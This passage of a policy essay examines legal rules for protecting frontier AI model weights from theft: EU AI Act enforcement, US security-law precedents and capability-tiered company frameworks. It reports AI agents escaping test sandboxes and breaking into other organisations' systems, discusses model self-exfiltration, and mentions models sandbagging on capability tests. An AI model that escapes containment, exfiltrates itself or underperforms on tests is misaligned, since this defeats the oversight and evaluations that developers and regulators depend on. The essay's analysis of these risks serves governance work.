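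The final text gives few numbers for security beyond the strength of encryption and the six-month check on permissions. It doesn't require developers to meet RAND's SL3 benchmark, and it mentions RAND's report only as an example of useful guidance. Instead, the Security Goal sets the minimum by defining the attackers that developers must protect against. This gives developers more freedom than a fixed security level would, but it makes compliance harder for the AI Office to assess. Checking whether a company encrypts its weights is fairly easy, but it takes considerable expertise to judge whether ten skilled criminals could still steal them.

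### Reporting a theft

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. It must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

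This duty applies even if nobody has been injured, unlike those in the three US state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The drafters evidently meant the deadline to cover thefts by people as well as attacks by models, because the code's glossary defines exfiltration to include the transfer of weights by an "unauthorised actor". The wording fits an ordinary theft slightly awkwardly, since the deadline applies if the model's "involvement" led to the breach, which better describes a model that attacks a company than one that a spy copies. It is less clear whether the deadline applies when an authorised engineer sells the files, although a regulator could argue that she had no authority to transfer them.

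### Fines and other powers

During the first year, the AI Office relied on meetings with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers these, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but since 2 August 2026 it has had stronger powers. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market.

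The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the European fine is much more likely to influence a large developer's security budget.

The Commission's investigatory powers are less suited to checking how developers protect weights than to assessing other risks. Testing a model can reveal whether it helps people build weapons, but not whether an employee could copy its weights. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes inspections of companies' premises only for certain AI systems, which are the products built on models. For the models themselves, it mentions requests for information and evaluations.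 The AI Office may therefore have to rely mainly on documents to learn how a developer guards its weights.

The European Commission has also announced a secure tool through which people who work with developers can report possible violations (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them.

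Most of those requests concerned copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a separate set, which according to Mondaq covered how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. That description matches much of Appendix 4. In November, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that all the companies had answered and that officials were studying the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission does not appear to have published its assessment of any company's security.

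Attention then moved to incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. In July, an OpenAI agent used an unknown software flaw to get from a test onto the internet and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems through an internet connection that should not have existed.

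These attacks by models did not involve theft of the models' weights, but they are relevant to security because sandboxes are also the code's default control against self-exfiltration. When a sandbox fails to keep an agent off the internet, one of the barriers to the model copying itself out is gone. The model would still need to reach its own weight files, which a developer can keep on different machines from those the agent works on.

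In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair as the first test of enforcement. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but complained that the Commission still lacked full information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A company that doesn't notice its agents breaking into other networks may also miss a careful attempt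 to steal its model weights.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 55.

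### Models that are not yet on the market

The dispute over these incidents could determine whether the Act protects the weights of models still in testing, which thieves want most. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

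A developer may test its newest model for months before release, and if the lawyers are right, Article 55(1)(d) would not require the developer to protect the weights during that time. The official's answer would help only partly, because if a spy copied an unreleased model in California, the theft would have no obvious effect on the European market until somebody used the model in Europe.

The Act's wording supports a broader duty that begins before a model's release. Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and Recital 115 refers to the entire lifecycle. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some obligations begin before release. However, Hardwareluxx notes that the Act generally exempts research,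 testing and development before a model enters the market.

Signatories of the code have promised to protect their models throughout development, even before release. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the Act did not cover unreleased models, the Commission would have trouble penalizing a signatory that guarded such a model's weights poorly.

### The size of the regulator

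The AI Office also needs enough people to examine what developers send it. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, which includes much more than weight security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

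In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the Act and the code fully. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Their examples were computing power and test results, but the problem is at least as serious for security. Outside researchers can test a released model themselves, but only the developer and anyone it lets in can see how it stores the weights.

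## Should the law demand reasonable protection or list the controls?

The EU code lists controls and lets a developer replace them, while SB 1047 would have required only reasonable protections. The difference matters most when a regulator wants to act before a theft or disagrees with a developer about whether an expensive measure is worthwhile. American regulators have faced the same choice in protecting hotel guests' card numbers, patients' records and fuel pipelines, and their experience is a partial guide to how each approach would work for model weights.

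### The case for a general standard

One argument for a reasonableness standard is that attacks and defences change. In mid-2024, for example, confidential computing was not yet ready for production. A legislature writing a list then would have had to either require something developers could not properly install or leave it out and let the list become outdated once the technology matured. A duty to provide reasonable protection needs no amendment, because it starts to require a measure when a sensible developer would use it.

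However, many of the most useful measures are slow to become outdated. Keeping few copies, stopping staff from reading the files directly and limiting outgoing data all work against thieves who get in by methods nobody has thought of yet. A legislature can also leave the list to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would, but that only helps if the regulator updates it quickly.

Developers' systems also differ. One company rents its servers from a cloud provider and another owns its data centres, and their chips may not support the same protections. Such differences are a serious problem for a law that has to suit both a hotel chain and a medical laboratory, but less so for a law on frontier weights, which covers a handful of companies whose systems a regulator could get to know individually. Some differences would remain, so the law should list controls but allow substitutes.

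Supporters of a general standard also worry that lists encourage box-ticking. A security team with a fixed budget will spend it on whatever the inspector checks. If the list includes phishing filters but not forgotten copies of the weights, the team will probably not look for the copies. But a general standard produces paperwork too, since a company that expects a lawsuit will collect reports from consultants who call its security reasonable. A law can also treat the list as a minimum, so that a developer with every listed control still has to show that its weights are safe. The EU code does this through its Security Goal.

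### What a company can know in advance

One objection to a reasonableness standard is that companies cannot tell what it requires. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Wyndham under a general ban on unfair business practices that does not mention computer security. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which specific practices the law required.

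The Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). It held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The statute called for weighing costs against benefits, including the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers at a given level of security, and the cost to consumers of stronger security. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases, but said a company has no right to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

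Wyndham was an easy case, at least as the FTC described it. The complaint accused the company of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, and of letting a hotel use "micros" as both username and password on a system made by Micros. The court did not decide whether these practices were unfair, but it thought Wyndham should have seen that it could lose in court, certainly after the second attack. A frontier developer would more likely be arguing about whether it should have adopted a difficult SL4 measure. The decision suggests that a law like SB 1047 would survive a vagueness challenge, but it would not help such a developer decide which measures to adopt.

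Court rulings could supply the missing detail, but slowly. The FTC began bringing cases over weak data security in 2005, and the vast majority ended in settlements. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that these settlements were little help in working out what the law specifically required. It gave more weight to the FTC's published complaints and to a 2007 guidebook that advised against many of the practices at issue. With so few frontier developers and no publicly confirmed theft from one of them, courts could take decades to produce a useful set of rulings on securing weights. Guidance from an expert agency could help much sooner.

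Judges would also be assessing the developer's security with the knowledge of how the theft happened. If a thief got in through a small software supplier, that supplier would look like the obvious weak point at trial, even though the security team may have had forty others to worry about and no particular reason to pick this one. A developer can partly protect itself by recording its reasoning at the time, which is one of the better arguments for making developers write security frameworks. A list avoids the problem for the measures on it, because a court only has to ask whether the developer had them in place.

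### When the whole industry is careless

A court with few precedents will probably ask what other developers do. Their practice could be a poor guide if there are only five or six of them and all have put off the same expensive measure. American courts have a well-known answer to this problem from The T.J. Hooper, a case about tugboats, in which the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

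In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up, and each lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The government weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of worsening winds the evening before. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast. The two tugs missed the broadcasts because their only radios, which belonged to the captains, didn't work. Their owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply radios either.

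Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces his opinion, in which he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that an industry may never set its own test of what is careful. Courts still rely on the case, and a federal court in Wisconsin cited it in 2023. A frontier developer could therefore be at fault for lacking a security measure that no competitor has.

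But the evidence in *Hooper* was unusually good. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the *Montrose*'s own captain testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard a forecast like the evening one. Hand also didn't need his broad statement to decide the case, because he found "no custom at all" about radios. One company supplied them, and the others left that to their crews. Confidential computing is harder to judge because it may slow a model down and nobody can show that it would have stopped a particular spy.

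Hand's narrower point may be more useful for weights. He reasoned that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. If one frontier developer stops its staff from reading weight files directly and its research continues as before, its competitors will struggle to argue that the measure is impractical. To make this comparison, an attorney general has to know what the careful developer does, and published frameworks often won't give enough detail.

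### Weighing the cost against the risk

In a later case, from 1947, Hand expressed the underlying test as a formula. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability. The *Wyndham* court described much the same comparison.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test might work for confidential computing. The measure would cost a developer $20 million a year in slower servers and extra engineers, and it would halve the yearly probability of a theft of the weights. A theft would do $2 billion of harm, $300 million of it to the developer and the rest to other people.

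| Yearly probability of theft without the measure | With it | Expected harm avoided per year | Is it worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | $5 million | No |
| 1% | 0.5% | $10 million | No |
| 2% | 1% | $20 million | Breaks even |
| 4% | 2% | $40 million | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | $100 million | Yes |

If the state's expert put the initial probability at 4 percent and the developer's expert put it at 1 percent, they would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on everything else. A judge would have little basis for choosing between them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many fires, but there is no such record for frontier weights, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about what the strongest attackers could do. The assumption that the measure halves the probability is just as uncertain.

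The size of the harm can matter even more. If the stolen model might help somebody cause a disaster, and the expected harm from a theft was $200 billion, cutting the yearly probability of theft from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 would avoid $50 million of expected harm a year. The measure would be worthwhile even if it achieved only that. The experts would then argue mainly about whether the model was really that dangerous, rather than about the probability of theft.

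The example also shows why a developer's own judgement isn't enough. If the probability is 4 percent, the measure reduces the developer's own expected losses by $6 million a year, so a company that considered only its own interests would not pay $20 million for it. The public would still want the company to buy it, since the total saving is $40 million.

When a rule lists the control, a legislature or regulator estimates these probabilities once, in advance, and everybody knows the result. The estimates are no easier to make, but nobody has to prove a probability in court after a theft. If the estimates are wrong, though, every developer either pays for a useless measure or goes without a necessary one until someone changes the rule.

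### Orders that a court can enforce

A reasonableness standard has another weakness, which appears when a regulator wins its case and wants the company to improve. An employee in the billing department of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, ran the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer against company policy, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

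In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because no court could enforce it. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert would testify that it does. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right, and the FTC would have to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back later for y and then z, until the court was in effect running the company.

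The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful, so the decision did not reject reasonableness as a legal duty. They also suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar general language and might be unenforceable too.

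This means that somebody will probably have to name specific controls for weights eventually. Under a law like SB 1047, an attorney general who found dangerously weak security would be wise to ask a court for a specific order, such as one requiring that no employee be able to copy the weights alone. An order to provide reasonable protection would lead to the same dispute between experts. If the state has to write a list of controls for each developer it sues, it might as well publish one list for all developers beforehand.

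The comparison is limited because *LabMD* is one federal appeals court's reading of the FTC's powers, which state courts need not follow. The court was also concerned with penalties for disobeying an order. A suit for penalties under a statute raises a different question, usually with a lower standard of proof, so a state could still punish a careless developer without telling it exactly what to do next.

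### Lists with a way out

The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records in the United States, shows how a list of controls can work when companies may depart from it. It labels many of its measures either "required" or "addressable". A hospital must adopt every required measure. For an addressable one, such as encrypting stored records, it must first assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If the hospital decides it isn't, it must record why and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate, so it can sometimes end up with neither the measure nor a substitute.

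This is weaker than the EU code's rule that a substitute control must always achieve the same objective. The hospital makes much of the decision itself, and it has an incentive to find encryption unreasonable if encryption is expensive.

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal from the US health department, would change this. It would make all the measures mandatory and remove the two categories, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their equipment and a map of their networks. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* gives the department's reasons, which include a rise in cyberattacks, common deficiencies that its investigators had found, and court decisions that affected enforcement.

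One such decision shows that lists also have problems. In 2021 a federal appeals court set aside a $4.3 million penalty against the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost devices holding unencrypted patient data. The rule called for "a mechanism" to encrypt records, and the court held that the hospital had one, even though staff had not used it on those devices. Similarly, a developer could comply with a rule requiring it to "have" confidential computing without using it to protect its model weights.

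HHS has not finished the reform. It moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The firm's lawyers suspect HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*, a blog post by a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations, reports that opponents want the proposal withdrawn and cite the government's estimate of about $9 billion in first-year costs. The proposal was still pending in November, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026).

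Even the proposed mandatory measures are vague in places. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), written for companies that make health-record software, criticizes the proposal because it would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The drafters may not have wanted to tie the rule to a method that could become obsolete, but companies would again have to guess what a regulator had in mind.

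HIPAA is partly a warning that regulators may find the same gaps repeatedly if each organisation decides for itself whether a control is reasonable. The cost argument applies poorly to weights, however. HIPAA covers everyone from large hospital chains to small dental practices, and their records are scattered over many computers. Frontier developers are few and rich, and they can keep their weights in a few places. But the health department has a long record of breaches to learn from, which a regulator of weights would lack.

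### From a list to approved plans

Pipeline regulators moved in the opposite direction. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel supply line to the US East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport screening, responded with emergency directives, including one in July that required specific technical measures by set deadlines. Operators objected that some measures suited office computers better than the industrial equipment that runs a pipeline, where a hurried software update can stop the flow.

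In July 2022 the TSA replaced most of the specific measures with required outcomes. For example, operators had to separate their office networks from their control systems, so that an attack on one would not stop the other from working safely. Each operator sent the TSA a plan for achieving these outcomes and had to follow it once the TSA approved it.

The 2022 approach gave operators more freedom, but the regulator still had to approve their plans. This is the main difference from HIPAA's addressable measures and from the state laws on AI frameworks, under which nobody has to approve the developer's promises. The pipeline directives also suggest that a regulator in a hurry could sensibly issue a rough list of controls first and replace parts of it once it understands the industry better.

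A pipeline regulator can test the outcome, because an operator can disconnect its office network for an hour and see whether fuel still flows. A developer cannot show in the same way that nobody has copied its weights. It can hire testers to try to copy them, but if they fail, a better team might still succeed. Rules about weights therefore have to rely more on checking the security measures, which favours naming at least some of them.

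### One control in four forms

The invented wordings below illustrate the differences using a single control, the hardware-protected memory that confidential computing relies on.

| Form | Possible wording | What a regulator would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness standard | "A developer shall protect unreleased weights as is reasonable given the risk of theft." | That a reasonable developer would have used protected memory |
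| Published-framework duty | "A developer shall publish how it protects weights in use, and shall do what it has published." | That the developer promised protected memory and didn't use it |
| Objective with an equivalence clause | "Nobody who controls a server may be able to read the weights in its memory. A developer shall use hardware-protected memory or show that another measure achieves this." | That the developer has neither the control nor an adequate substitute |
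| Enumerated control | "A developer shall decrypt unreleased weights only inside hardware-protected memory." | That weights were decrypted anywhere else |

Suppose a developer runs its newest model on 10,000 servers, 500 of which are older machines that lack the protection. The developer uses the older machines because customers are waiting. If the law lists that protection as a required control, an inspector who finds the model running on one of those machines has found a violation and doesn't have to judge the risk.

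If the law requires developers to follow the security frameworks they publish, compliance depends on what each developer wrote. A developer that leaves some servers without protected memory has broken a promise to use it on every server, but not necessarily a promise to use it "where practicable".

If the law sets an objective and includes an equivalence clause, the developer has to explain what protects the weights on the 500 machines. It might say that two administrators must log in together. That makes theft by one administrator harder, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes control of a machine through a software flaw and reads its memory. The substitute therefore fails, and the regulator can conclude this before any theft, although it needs technical staff who understand the argument.

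Under the reasonableness standard, the developer could argue that 5 percent of its servers posed little extra risk and that replacing them early would have cost too much. The state would answer that a thief needs only one server with a complete copy. The state's argument seems better, but the state might have to hire experts and go to trial to prove it, and it would probably not learn about the old machines until something went wrong.

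A rule that lists a specific control is the easiest to enforce but adapts worst when circumstances change. If researchers found a flaw that let an intruder read the protected memory, a developer could keep using that memory and still comply, but would break the law by switching to a better method before the regulator updated the rule. In principle, a reasonableness standard avoids both problems.

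### Objectives with default controls

A law that states an objective and a default control avoids many of these problems. A developer that wants certainty can install the default, and a developer with unusual systems can replace it. If the default stops working, the objective still applies. This approach also reduces the two-experts problem from *LabMD*, because experts can usually say more about whether a measure stops an intruder from reading a server's memory than about whether a whole security programme is reasonable.

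The United Kingdom has taken a looser approach. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general, from a small business's chatbot to a frontier model. Under the code, developers should put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights could be confidential. The code doesn't name a default control for weights or specify which attackers the protections should stop. Other provisions are slightly more specific. For instance, developers should keep an inventory of their assets and create separate development environments in which people have only the access they need.

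The UK government left detail out of the code because it did not want the code to be prescriptive, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). It put practical advice in a separate implementation guide. It had asked whether the draft gave enough detail to improve security, and of 107 respondents, 45 percent said yes, 32 percent said no and 23 percent did not know. The government described this as majority support, although fewer than half had said yes. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

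"Proportionate" suits a voluntary code that covers thousands of very different organisations, because a list of controls strict enough for a frontier developer would be far too strict for most of them. The word would be much less useful as the only standard in a binding duty on frontier developers, because it leaves open the same questions as "reasonable". The government's response also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems, but its September 2026 AI update lists no bill that would impose them.

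The arguments against a list are weaker for those few companies than in most areas of security law. A good rule could require a few basic measures outright, such as a register of every copy and a ban on anyone moving the weights alone. It could set an objective and a default control for newer or more expensive measures, including confidential computing. A general duty of reasonable protection could cover anything the drafters missed.

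The rule would also have to specify who decides whether a substitute is good enough. Under the EU code, a developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so it could rely on a bad substitute for months before anyone objected. The TSA's practice of approving plans first is safer. Prior approval would be slow for thousands of companies, but with only a handful of developers, a regulator with staff qualified to judge the substitutes could review each one before it replaced the default.

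## Should the required security rise with a model's capabilities?

Lawmakers who require specific controls must still decide how strict those controls should be. Security that suits a model able to help build a biological weapon would be excessive for one that can barely write a working program. The law could set several capability thresholds, each a stated level of dangerous ability, and assign a security level to each. For example, a developer might need SL3 for a model that could guide an amateur through making a known pathogen, and SL4 for one that could replace a team of AI researchers.

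Many developers already have voluntary policies that tie security to a model's capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted nine company policies with capability thresholds. The policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI contain terms that a legislature could borrow, but also terms that let the companies avoid their commitments.

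### Which abilities call for which protection

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows RAND's levels most closely. For models that could add to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "security level 2+", or SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's benchmarks, so it doesn't promise particular measures.

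The higher levels apply to AI research because a thief who could automate that research might soon have much more dangerous models than the stolen one. Google goes no higher than SL3 for models that only accelerate the research, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems and ways of working, which a thief would not get with the weights.

Google's reason for asking for less security for models that help with weapons is weaker. It argues that the people who would gain most from such help have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights the way a crime syndicate could (RAND's OC3). But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and then those people would not need to steal anything. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security had to stop. It thought large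 numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's refusals, than through theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For High models it requires controls such as encryption, strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits, but it does not specify how capable an attacker these controls should stop. It sets no controls for Critical models, but OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified some.

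METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can adapt to comply with the EU code, recommends SL3 for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. METR warns that the example measures may not be sufficient. Even so, a legislature would have two careful documents that recommend different levels of security for similar biological abilities.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

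Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, but did not lower any existing protections.

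Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, argues that if one developer pauses development to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Company | Threshold | Security | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
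| Google DeepMind | Adds to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Yes. Google may accept less if similar models elsewhere are no better protected |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Can automate any team's AI research | SL4 | Same, and Google emphasises that the whole field must adopt it |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Capable of catastrophic harm | Enough to keep risk acceptable | No |
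| Anthropic, 2026 | Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | At least the existing ASL-3 protections | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Replaces rare experts in making new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Only the SL4 part |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Ambitious security research and close internal monitoring; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Only the SL4 part |
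| OpenAI | High | The controls described above | Partly. OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI | Critical | None specified; development halts until OpenAI specifies some | Partly, as for High |

The exceptions differ in how much they allow. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly admit that it is relaxing its safeguards, and keep them more protective than the rival's. Google may also judge its security adequate on other grounds. Anthropic would delay a model that had automated AI research if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that it did not yet match.

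California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but using these exceptions probably wouldn't break the law. The developer's voluntary policy also may not be the framework the law requires it to follow. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

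The companies' worry about rivals is a good argument for legislation, because a statute could impose SL4 simultaneously on all the developers it covers. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. But a national law would not bind a foreign company with an equally capable model, and American developers would still argue that strict security makes them lose their lead without preventing anyone from getting the capability.

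### Three legal triggers on four hard cases

A law could raise the required security with the amount of computing power used in training, which the US statutes already use to decide which models they cover. It could instead base the requirement on the results of capability tests, as the company policies mostly do. Or it could make each developer set its own security goal based on what its models can do, like the EU code's Security Goal.

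| Case | Training compute | Measured capability | Developer's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that is dangerous in one field | Misses it | Catches it if somebody tests it | Catches it if the developer recognises the danger |
| A model that crosses a threshold during training | Works, because the developer plans the computing power beforehand | Too late for weights already copied | Works if the developer saw it coming |
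| A test that understates ability | Unaffected | Fails unless the threshold has a safety margin | Probably fails, since the developer relies on the same test |
| Later training that raises ability | Misses it if the training is cheap | Catches it at the next test | Catches it if the developer revises the goal |

Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion weights mainly on biology, using far less than 10^26 operations. A rule based on computing power would not cover it. The model would also be unusually easy to steal. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 10 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in less than three hours at 1 megabyte a second, compared with 23 days for the trillion-weight model described earlier. A capability test could identify such a model, but only if the law required the company to run one. A rule based on computing power would also require expensive security for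 a large model with no dangerous abilities.

A model can cross a capability threshold before its developer has finished it, as OpenAI's Astra may have done. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. But the weights already existed by then, so the new encryption would not have helped if a spy had copied them in July.

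OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The post covers misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. It describes refusals and monitoring at length, but neither would restrain a thief who had the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the post which attackers OpenAI's weight security could stop.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The problem is worse for theft than for ordinary misuse, since a thief can retrain the stolen model and spend months learning to get more out of it. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches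 a critical level. But Google may move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from that level, so the safety margin depends on the company's judgement.

Test results go out of date as a developer keeps training a model. The November 2025 version of METR's example framework calls for lighter tests each time "effective compute" doubles, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also calls for tests after each later phase of training and before the model gets new tools. In 2024, however, Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six because its staff were too busy running tests to improve them.

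More testing does not help with copies already stolen. A thief with last month's weights might be able to do the later training himself, and new tools can make an old copy more capable without changing its weights. The law should therefore base the required security on what a thief could soon make the model do, which is often more than it can do when tested.

No single trigger suits all four cases. Computing power works well as an early signal that a developer must have basic protection in place and start testing. Test results are better for deciding whether the developer needs more protection. The developer's own security goal can cover some of what these two miss, but a regulator would have to be able to reject a goal that was too low.

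### Six doublings during construction

Some protection takes much longer to build than a model takes to improve. Suppose a sufficiently secure facility takes two years to build, and the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Task length would double six times during construction, to 64 times its starting value.

METR's example framework requires SL3 before a company develops a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. If a law used the same threshold but let the developer wait for a test result before starting to build a secure facility, the facility would open when models could do tasks that take an expert 64 working days, or about three months. To have it ready in time, the developer would have to start when models could only do tasks that take an expert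 seven and a half minutes, a level that no sensible test would classify as dangerous.

| Tasks double in length every | Doublings in two years | Longest tasks when the facility opens, if building starts at eight hours | Longest tasks when building must start, to be ready at eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 64 working days | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 working days | 30 minutes |
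| 12 months | 2 | 4 working days | 2 hours |

Slower progress gives the developer more time, but even if task length doubles only once a year, the developer has to start well before its model reaches the threshold. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, which is log₂(threshold ÷ current task length). If models can do one-hour tasks and the threshold is eight hours, three doublings remain. At four months each, they take a year, so a developer that needs two years to build the required security would finish a year after its model reaches the threshold, even if it started now.

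A law can require the developer to forecast when it will reach the next capability threshold, and to start building the required security once the time left is no longer than the construction time plus a margin for error. METR's example framework already has developers estimate when they will reach higher tiers. Many security measures need less warning. If a company can centralise its copies of the weights in four months, model capabilities double only once in that time, and a capability test with a reasonable safety margin may be enough.

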